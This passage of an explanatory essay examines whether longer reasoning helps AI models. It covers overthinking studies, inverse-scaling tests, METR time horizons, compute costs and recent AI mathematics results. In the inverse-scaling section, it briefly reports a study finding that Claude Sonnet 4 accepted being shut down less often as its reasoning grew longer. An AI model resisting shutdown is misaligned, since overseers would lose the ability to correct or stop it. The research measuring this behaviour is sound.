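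How well a model uses a long run also depends on what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's latest benchmark, consists of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, the program that connects a model to the test. The same model scored 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

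Context management determines which parts of a long record a model can still see. Without it, a model can lose a rule it worked out an hour earlier and use its remaining budget to find it again. The two scores don't isolate thinking time, because the harnesses may also have led Astra to use different amounts of compute. But the 37-point gap came without any change to the model, so a curve that levels off may reflect poor record-keeping rather than a limit on how well the model can reason.

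## When does longer thinking fail to help, or hurt?

Longer thinking can stop helping, and in some tests models score lower when they think for longer. Some of these failures come from the way a particular generation of models handles long text, and newer models have partly overcome them. Others occur because there is no reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and more compute does little to fix that.

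### Giving up a correct answer

A model that keeps reconsidering can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, which researchers call overthinking. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) looked for overthinking in two open models with 32 billion parameters, s1-32B and R1-32B, the second of which was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used budget forcing to stop or prolong the reasoning, and recorded each model's answer every 500 tokens up to 16,000.

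On 60 AIME problems, R1-32B scored 28.2% with 500 tokens, 55.8% with 12,000 and 54.9% with 16,000. s1-32B also peaked at 12,000 tokens, scoring 47.6%, then fell to 45.8%. The best length depended heavily on difficulty. On MATH problems, it ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest of the five levels to about 7,500 for the hardest.

The researchers also read 80 cases in which R1-32B went from a right answer to a wrong one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In one, it correctly counted 220 arrangements, then reasoned that it might have counted some twice and changed its answer to 198. In another 16 cases, it tried a second valid method and made a mistake, and in the other 10, its writing became repetitive and unfocused.

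Some of the study's numbers are inconsistent, though. Zhou and colleagues count 43 changes from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. That would leave R1-32B with 18 fewer correct answers out of 60, a drop of 30 percentage points, but they report that its accuracy rose by 1.1 points over the same range. R1-32B's decline after 12,000 tokens is also only about half a problem. The study is therefore better evidence that models abandon right answers than of how often they do so.

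It makes sense that longer thinking hurts accuracy on easy problems first, because the model has few wrong answers to correct there. Suppose revision corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. On hard problems that the model initially gets right 30% of the time, revision raises accuracy by 12.5 points, but on easy problems that it initially gets right 90% of the time, revision lowers accuracy by 2.5 points.

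Agarwal and colleagues found something similar when they compared short and long chains on AIME and GPQA Diamond problems. Harder problems usually produce longer chains, so they used only problems that had both short and long chains. The table gives the accuracy of five of their eight models.

| Model | Easy, short chain | Easy, long chain | Hard, short chain | Hard, long chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
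| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| R1-32B | 92% | 62% | 33% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |

All eight models did worse on easy problems when their chains of thought were long. On hard problems, R1 also did worse with long chains, but the newer GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B did better. Agarwal and colleagues suspect the reinforcement learning algorithm explains the difference, because the one used to train R1 has a known bias related to answer length.

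Long chains can also result from mistakes instead of causing them. A model that makes a mistake often writes more while trying to correct it, so cutting the chain short wouldn't necessarily have produced a correct answer. The comparison still suggests that newer models waste less of their extra thinking on hard problems, but it provides no evidence that they have stopped overthinking easy ones.

### Losing track in a long chain

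Forcing a model to continue avoids this ambiguity, because the researchers decide how long it thinks. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) used budget forcing to add rounds of thinking to two small models trained on R1's reasoning, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Average accuracy across five benchmarks peaked after two extra rounds, at 6.9% above normal for the smaller model and 9.0% above normal for the larger. With many more rounds, the models became repetitive and less accurate.

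The researchers think the models had too much of their own earlier reasoning to process. Every round stays in a model's context, which after many rounds is full of repeated and contradictory arguments. Their method therefore deletes everything except the question, the first chain of thought and the shortest extra round so far. It keeps the shortest round because shorter reasoning is right more often on average.

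Deleting old reasoning prevented the collapse. After 100 or more rounds, accuracy was 13.7% above normal for the smaller model and at least 9.5% above normal for the larger. But thinking for that long added little, since the smaller model's gain had stayed between 7.6% and 14.8% from six rounds onward.

Muennighoff and colleagues reported in early 2025 that their methods eventually leveled off, became hard to control or reached the limit on how much text a model can read at once. These problems have since shrunk considerably, and some of the models in AISI's more recent tests still make progress after tens of millions of tokens.

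### Distractions and false leads

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to make longer thinking hurt performance. In the simplest, they tell a model that it has an apple and an orange, add irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and ask how many fruits it has, which is always two.

The researchers varied the amount of thinking in two ways. In the controlled tests, they asked for more or less of it. In the natural tests, they let a model answer each question five times and ranked the answers by length. With irrelevant mathematics in the question, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With irrelevant code, it fell to about 80% in the controlled tests. When the question contained five distractions, DeepSeek-R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in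 its longest, but it showed no such drop in the controlled tests.

The models tended to try to use every piece of information. They often considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractions. OpenAI's o3 mostly resisted the irrelevant details but had trouble with trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. One such question mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Adding more distractions improved o3's accuracy, apparently because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognize.

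In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to actual grades. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study time. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades less well. When the researchers included 8 or 16 students with their actual grades, the model had real cases to compare its ideas with, this shift largely disappeared, and the extra reasoning did less damage.

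Results on logic puzzles were more mixed. In the natural tests, the longest answers were less accurate and full of second-guessing, but asking the model to think longer sometimes helped. Here too, some answers were probably long because the model was already struggling with the puzzle.

Longer thinking can also change what a model says about itself. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% with little reasoning to 47% with a lot. For o3, the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

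Gema and colleagues found no decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so these results show that the failure can happen, but not that it is common. They tested nine models, all released by mid-2025. The newer ones did not clearly do better, since o3 handled the distractions better than Opus 4, which came out a month later.

### Puzzles that keep growing

Apple researchers tested a different limit in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave models four kinds of puzzle and gradually made the puzzles larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3.

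On small puzzles, the ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models, or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones both kinds scored zero. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the models also wrote much less once a puzzle was too large for them.

Critics replied that flaws in the tests explained some of the models' failures. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs, but Apple had included such cases and counted the models' answers as failures. Apple has since limited its analysis of this puzzle to fewer than six pairs.

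*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus according to its human coauthor, also attributes the failures to limits on answer length. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and more than a million for 20. A model might have learned the method and still not have room to write out every move. The reply recommends accepting other forms of answer, which could include a program that generates the moves.

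The length limit is a good explanation for 20 disks but a poor one for eight, where Apple had already found an almost complete collapse. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a retest with up to eight disks and a 30,000-token limit, and concludes that the limit was not the main problem.

A small, constant error rate could produce much of the collapse. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it solves 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and almost none with ten. At 99.9% per move, it would solve 77% of the puzzles with eight disks. The score can therefore drop suddenly without a sudden change in how the model reasons, as long as the model fails to catch its mistakes. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less.

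Reasoning models don't always fail as puzzles get larger. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models records of experiments and asked which two of several variables determined the outcome. R1 stayed nearly perfect as the number of variables rose from 3 to 16, while V3 quickly fell toward chance when it had to answer immediately. But this task grows more slowly than the Tower of Hanoi. Sixteen variables make only 120 possible pairs, while each disk added to the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves.

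Newer models can carry out much longer procedures than these. In AISI's tests, some completed a simulated network attack that took at least 30 million tokens. But a model attacking a network sees the result of each action and can try again, while a model writing out a full list of moves gets no such help. The attack shows that models have become better at long tasks, but not how well they would do on Apple's puzzles.

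### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose 1% of a model's answers to a problem are right, and a checker passes every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it will pass 100 right ones and 99 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time. Sampling more answers makes it more likely that at least one will pass, but doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

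In general, if a share p of the answers is right and the checker passes a share e of the wrong ones, the probability that an accepted answer is right is

p / (p + e·(1 − p)).

If a checker has a 1% error rate, an answer it accepts is right 99% of the time when the model's chance of solving the problem (p) is 50%, but only 9% of the time when p is 0.1%. The checker's approval is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where checking is most needed.

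In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write at least 200 solutions to each of a set of short programming problems, and accepted those that passed the benchmark's original tests. They then ran the accepted programs through a much more thorough set of tests. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. For some of these models, even an unlimited number of attempts would have given lower accuracy than a single attempt by GPT-4o.

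A wrong program can also do more harm than having no program. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −c, an accepted answer is worth using only if its probability of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% when c is 4. With that penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in one of the experiments, even though the researchers treated computing as free. The models solved easy problems in the first few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard problems, where a larger share of the accepted programs were wrong.

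Better checking can raise the limit. In the example with 10,000 answers, a second check with the same error rate would let through about one wrong answer instead of 99, if the two checks' mistakes were unrelated. A vote among the accepted answers can also help if the wrong ones differ from one another. But two sets of tests often miss the same bug, and many models make the same mistakes. A formal proof checker avoids this problem because it does not accept wrong proofs.

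Stroebl and colleagues tested only models from 2024 and earlier. Newer models get far more of these programs right on the first attempt, so a program that passes the same tests is more likely to be correct. The limit still applies to problems that newer models rarely get right, which are the ones where people most want to use extra attempts.

### Research without an answer key

For much research, nobody has even an imperfect set of tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it started with. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to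 the model, and separate computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 study collaborators who answered a question about this in advance had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Long technical work is clearly one area where agents fail less than they used to.

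Both papers were still poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the original authors gave one a 2 and the other a 1. They liked many of the agents' initial ideas, which resembled their own, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, badly designed tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it was looking for could work. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

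More thinking helped up to a point, since trial runs without reasoning had produced even worse papers. But both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have changed the result. When they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its whole budget in just over two days and found better data, but made many of the same mistakes.

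The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The graders had also spent months on the same questions, so the study did not compare AI with people given equal time. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. The researchers plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

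The agents asked another copy of the model to review their drafts, and in 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and making smaller claims, not by starting again.

A better agent might write many papers and use such reviews to pick the best, or a developer could use the reviews as a reward in training. Both uses require a reviewer that can tell good research from bad. Both papers in this experiment were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate.

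## How do models and people compare when both get more time?

People also do better work when they have longer to think, so a model whose score rises with time isn't necessarily catching up with them. A fair comparison measures both over the same range of times. Suppose a model scores 40 points after one hour and gains 5 with each doubling of its time, while a person scores 10 after one hour and gains 15 with each doubling. The model leads by 30 points after one hour, they are level after eight hours, and the person leads by 20 after 32. A test that ended after two hours would miss this reversal, because the model would still be 20 points ahead.

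### Two, eight and 32 hours

RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, measured how both models and people improve with more time on machine-learning research. It has seven open-ended tasks, such as making a training program run faster or building a language model without some of the usual operations. Hjalmar Wijk, Tao Lin and colleagues recruited 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. On each task, the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, so partial progress counts and an attempt that beats the reference scores above 1.

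With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. In Forethought's essay on logarithmic charts, Ord used METR's chart of these results to show what good returns to thinking time would look like. The human curve starts among the models' curves but is steeper, so it rises above them.

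A person probably spends much of the first two hours reading unfamiliar code, which an agent can read in seconds, so the agents' early lead may have little to do with the quality of their thinking. The human result for 32 hours is the best of several eight-hour attempts, and no expert worked on a task for that long. Part of the rise in human scores therefore comes from choosing the best of several people, just as repeated sampling chooses the best of several model attempts.

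Chess shows more clearly how the same people perform with more or less time. The psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared grandmasters' games at normal tournament speed with their rapid games, and found more and larger errors in the rapid ones. In an experiment by Jerad Moxley and colleagues, both experts and weaker players settled on better moves than they had first preferred. So even people with excellent intuition gain from deliberate thought, at least over minutes and hours. These studies don't show how much a player would gain from thinking about one position for a month.

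### Faster training code

The agents in RE-Bench ran on models that are now two years old, and newer models are much better at at least one similar task. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

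Anthropic calls this superhuman, which is probably fair when people and models get equal time. But it gives only one data point for people, an estimate that a researcher would take four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster. That is a modest result, and it doesn't show the best people can do. A 4-times speedup is two doublings, so each doubling takes two to four hours. A 52-times speedup is 5.7 doublings, which would take 11 to 23 hours at a constant pace. People would surely need longer than that, since they find the easy improvements first, and it's possible that no person would reach 52 times at all. Anthropic's one estimate isn't enough to tell whether anyone would.

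A second result from Anthropic has the same gap. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000.

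If each researcher worked 40 hours, the agents worked ten times as many hours in total, though they may well have taken less elapsed time because they ran in parallel. Nobody knows how much of the gap the researchers would have recovered in 800 hours. The agents designed all their experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Both of Anthropic's results also come from its own reports on its own models.

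### Time horizons

METR now uses RE-Bench as part of a larger set of tasks that measures models in units of human time. It hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve to its success rate. In its simplest form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

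where t is the time a person needs for the task and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic now puts the doubling time at about four months. It cites METR's figures of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

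The last two values are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

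The human side of the measurement has problems too. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that accounting for failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time hardly changes, because the correction affects old and new models alike.

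Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

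### What a long horizon means

A time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long a model works on them. METR says that when agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they look up less information and often write correct code on the first try. So on many of these tasks, current models do at least as well as skilled contractors given the same amount of time.

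A longer time horizon isn't evidence that a model can do more than people can, because people have already done most of the tasks used to measure it. A model with a 16-hour horizon has an even chance of completing work that a professional with about five years' experience can finish in two days. A model with a one-month horizon could often do what that professional does in a month, but people might still be able to do everything the model can. Because the horizon is measured by how long people take, it can't represent a result that people couldn't reach in any amount of time.

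The people METR times start with little background on the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and expects someone who already knows the project to be faster. It also chooses tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and has found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when automated tests score it.

The difference between benchmark tasks and ordinary work may be very large. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares METR-based estimates with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the companies didn't use METR's tasks or methods, but they are too large to be explained by uncertainty in how METR timed people.

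METR's tasks are hard to split up. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Horizons therefore reflect an ability to build on earlier work, which many short attempts can't replace.

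METR revised its tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

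Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's research judgment is improving. It found 129 moments when its researchers had taken a session in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestions to the researchers' 51% of the time. Five months later, that figure was 64% for Mythos Preview. This doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when they had chosen badly.

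### Is the progress mostly extra spending?

If new models do longer tasks mainly because they think for longer, their progress could slow when the extra thinking becomes too expensive. Ord argues that most of the gains from reasoning models come from longer thinking. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier Claude model he assumed it was built from. He estimated what the reasoning model would score if it used no more tokens than the earlier one, then attributed any advantage at that point to better training and the rest of its advantage to longer thinking.

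| Test | Total gain (points) | At equal length | From longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest MATH problems | 34 | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Practice AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 |

The split depends on how one assigns credit, because the earlier model couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, and reinforcement learning taught its successor to do so. Ord acknowledges this, but points out that a developer pays for training once and for long reasoning every time someone uses the model.

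*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) divides the cost of a task at a model's time horizon by the number of hours a person would need, which gives the model's hourly rate for human work. Ord read these rates from a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows as it spends more. The best human rate on the chart was $120 an hour. At their cheapest, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3. But the rates rose steeply near the limit of what each model could do, to $13 for Grok 4 and $350 for o3.

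Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord concludes that part of METR's trend comes from increases in spending that can't continue, and that affordable agents will fall further behind the best results. He calls the evidence moderate. It covers only a few models, and METR's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates. Some models also gave their answers only at the last moment, so their curves may understate what they could do on a small budget.

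Redwood Research distinguished longer tasks from extra thinking in a reply to Ord. To tell the two apart, it proposes measuring a model's cost as a share of what a human would cost for the same task. If a new model does tasks twice as long for twice the money, the share stays the same and developers can repeat the improvement. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 kept the share steady, though it illustrated the point with invented data. It thinks the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad were probably an exception.

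Redwood expects each model's costs to rise at the same rate as a person's up to some task length, after which each further gain would take much more compute. For example, it suggests that eight times as much compute might then double the horizon on tasks that are easy to check. Going from one hour to 16 takes four doublings, so the model would need 8⁴ = 4,096 times as much compute, while a person would need 16 times as many hours. The table shows the resulting costs for a person who costs $120 an hour and a model that starts at 1% of the person's cost.

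| Task length | Person's cost | Model's cost | Model's share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $120 | $1.20 | 1% |
| 2 hours | $240 | $9.60 | 4% |
| 4 hours | $480 | $77 | 16% |
| 8 hours | $960 | $614 | 64% |
| 16 hours | $1,920 | $4,915 | 256% |

A model can therefore be a hundred times cheaper than a person on short tasks and still cost more on long ones.

GPT-5's figures in Ord's analysis are close to this example. It cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. The longer tasks were 2.7 times as long and cost 25 times as much, so each doubling of length multiplied the cost by about ten. This ratio would be the same if METR's price estimates were too high by a constant factor.

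The human line on METR's chart is straight by definition, because METR defines a task's length by how long people take, so an eight-hour task costs eight times as much as a one-hour task. The line therefore doesn't show that people get steady returns from time. RE-Bench is better evidence because it scores the work without counting the time spent, and people gained more from extra time on it than 2024 models did.

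Newer models get better returns from extra tokens, at least in cybersecurity. AISI found that 20 times the tokens gave seven times the horizon there. At that rate, going from one-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks would take about 70 times as many tokens, far fewer than in Redwood's example but still more than the 16-fold increase in time a person needs. The models' cost relative to a person's roughly tripled over the range AISI tested, so by Redwood's measure some of the gain came from extra thinking.

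The models were still cheap to run. Tasks near the 14-hour horizon probably cost more than AISI's average of about $10 per run, but even at $100 each, the models would cost about $7 for each hour the work would take a human. Ord's warning that agents were approaching human prices fits o3 and GPT-5 much better than it fits these models.

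## Have long-thinking models solved problems that no person had solved?

In July 2025, two AI models, one of them from OpenAI, reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Both solved five of the six problems and failed on the hardest. Vatter points out in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* that this tied them for 27th place with 46 students, who used far fewer resources. The Olympiad can't show whether models can solve problems that no person had solved, because contest problems already have known solutions.

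Open problems vary widely in difficulty. One can stay open for 50 years because everyone who tries it fails, or because hardly anyone tries. Many AI results answer questions left by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who posed hundreds of them. According to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*, the mathematician Terence Tao has warned that the difficulty of these problems ranges over several orders of magnitude. OpenAI researchers made an early claim that GPT-5 had found a solution to an Erdős problem, but it had only located one that was already published. GPT-5.2 Pro later solved another Erdős problem that had no known solution in the literature.

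*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a 2026 lecture in which Tao listed the information usually missing from announcements that AI has solved an open problem. Developers announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the cost and the number of attempts. They don't publish the prompts, so nobody can tell how much people helped. It is also often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Long thinking might therefore have contributed less to a result than it seems.

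### Two hours with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields Medalist, looked for open problems that might be easy. Papers about a new mathematical quantity often raise many questions, and their authors may not have a week or two to spend on each. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) describes giving the model several such questions from a paper by Mel Nathanson.

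One of these problems was about sumsets. If A is a set of k whole numbers, its sumset contains every sum of two members of A. Nathanson had shown that numbers below 2^k are enough to produce every possible sumset size, and asked whether smaller numbers would also work. In 17 minutes, the model found a construction in which the largest number grows only in proportion to k². For a set of 40 numbers, 2^k is about a trillion, while k² is 1,600. Nathanson's argument had in effect relied on the powers of 2, whose pairwise sums are all different. The model used a well-known, more compact set with the same property.

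A harder version of the question allows sums of more than two members. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had proved a bound that grows exponentially with k. The model started from his paper and first made what he called a routine improvement. It then reduced the bound to a polynomial, after 23 minutes of thinking and 32 minutes of writing up.

Rajagopal's sets contained sequences such as 1, 4, 16, 64, whose terms grow exponentially. His proof mainly needed pairs in which one number is four times the other. The model chose numbers u₁, u₂ and so on whose small sums never coincide by accident, then also included 4u₁, 4u₂ and so on. This gives about half as many such pairs but keeps all the numbers much smaller.

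Rajagopal thought the proof was almost certainly correct and the idea, as far as he could tell, completely original. He said he would have been proud to come up with it after a week or two of thought. By that estimate, the model easily met the equal-time yardstick against a talented student who knew the problem very well. It met the all-time yardstick only in a narrow sense, because few people had worked on the question. Gowers compares the result to a reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis and says it relied heavily on Rajagopal's ideas.

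People may also have helped more than Gowers's account suggests. He says his own mathematical input was zero, but Rajagopal writes that he asked the model, through Gowers, whether any sets behaved like his series while containing only much smaller numbers. Rajagopal didn't know whether such sets existed, but he had identified what was missing. The work on his problem took just under two hours, including the writing, so it is better evidence that a model can think quickly and draw on wide knowledge than that it benefits from thinking for a very long time.

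### Problems with unpublished solutions

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests models on problems from mathematicians' own work. The contributors have solved these problems but never put the solutions online. A model therefore can't use them to show that it has solved a problem no person had, but it does have to do research-level mathematics without a published proof to copy.

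The first round, in February 2026, had ten problems and a one-week deadline. The technology site The Sociable reports that when the organizers tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, the models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. OpenAI used an unreleased model and thought five or six of its proofs were probably right, although mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one. Mathematicians also worked alongside OpenAI's model during the week, even though the rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the entrants' models together solved more than half the problems, with varying levels of autonomy.

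The organizers ran the second round themselves, in June, with four systems that used publicly available models. Thirty expert referees graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems, depending on how strictly one treats small flaws. A system built by researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University solved six or seven. This system used the same ChatGPT model but could turn to others, including Claude and Gemini, when that model got stuck.

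The two extra problems were therefore solved without further training of the main model. The gain may come from more computation, the other models' knowledge, or both. On one problem, an AI used a strategy that the people who posed it had thought of but found too tedious to carry out, so the capacity for long, tedious work is a good explanation of that success. Howlett also says the models are particularly good at finding obscure references, so the lack of a published solution doesn't rule out help from the literature.

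### Ten results for $2,000

The first AI result on a famous open problem came on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs in a finite set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians have since used the work in several papers, including one that disproves another well-known conjecture. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said he had found it with Claude Fable 5.

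On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. One concerns groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. A group is sofic if finite structures can approximate it in a particular way. Mathematicians had wondered since 1999 whether every group is sofic, and Astra constructed one that isn't. Another concerns coloring the lines that join every pair of points in a set. With two colors, six points guarantee a triangle with sides all of one color. Astra showed that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially as the number of colors increases.

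OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a proof-checking language. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no unproven steps. Readers still have to confirm that the formal statements match the original problems, but that is much easier than checking 249 pages of proofs.

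The $2,000 figure excludes the cost of failed attempts. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying the company had tried other major problems without success. Brown added that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each problem and could use much more inference compute. He didn't say how many problems the model had failed to solve. At $200 per problem, ten solutions would mean a 50% success rate if OpenAI tried 20 problems, but a 0.5% success rate and a total cost of $400,000 if it tried 2,000.

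Specialists also found that some of the ideas were less new than they seemed. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator published in 2016. The construction of the non-sofic group combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a coauthor of the 2019 paper, still called the result both creative and elementary.

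OpenAI first said that the ten problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, but later corrected this. Miller accused the company of plagiarism. Il Foglio's *What can we learn from Astra’s results on the ten maths problems?* (2026) notes that this was one researcher's accusation, not a finding by a journal or an integrity body. OpenAI said it would update the paper in line with normal academic practice.

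The missing citations are unfair to the earlier researchers and could also mislead readers. Someone who doesn't know about the 2016 and 2019 papers might think that Astra answered a decades-old question entirely by itself, when people had already done part of the work. Combining known ideas in a way no specialist had managed is still an achievement, and mathematicians often make progress that way. But it suggests that wide knowledge of the literature contributed a great deal to the result.

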